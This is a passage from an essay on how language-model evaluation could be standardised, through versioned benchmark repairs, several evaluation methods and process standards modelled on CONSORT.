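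Maintainers can repair standards as faults appear and give each repair a version number, as some already do with benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes how Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to be harder than its predecessors, soon needed a verified revision. Scores from before and after such a repair shouldn't be compared directly. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged from SWE-bench Verified, average performance rose by 9.9% and the ranking of models changed. Repair still seems worthwhile, because the old scores partly measured the faults.

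A standard could also require several methods instead of one. As in chemistry, a fixed error in any one method would then show up as disagreement between methods. The methods need to differ, because three bias benchmarks marked by the same kind of language model could all be wrong together. The format results suggest that a better standard would require at least two formats, such as multiple choice and free text with human marking, and have evaluators report any disagreement instead of averaging the results. This costs more, and readers who want a single number won't like it.

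The best-supported reply is to standardise the process and leave the content open. Under CONSORT, researchers report how they assigned patients to treatments, but they choose which drug to test. An equivalent standard for language models would require evaluators to have the answer key checked independently, keep some items out of the tuning, and report uncertainty, whatever the test. These requirements should outlast any one benchmark, so slow revision would do much less damage.

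Process standards give up some of the comparability people wanted from standardisation, because two evaluators who follow the same process can still choose different tests. Someone also has to check that evaluators follow the standards. Most of the trials that *COMPare* examined had misreported their outcomes, even though the five medical journals had endorsed a process standard.
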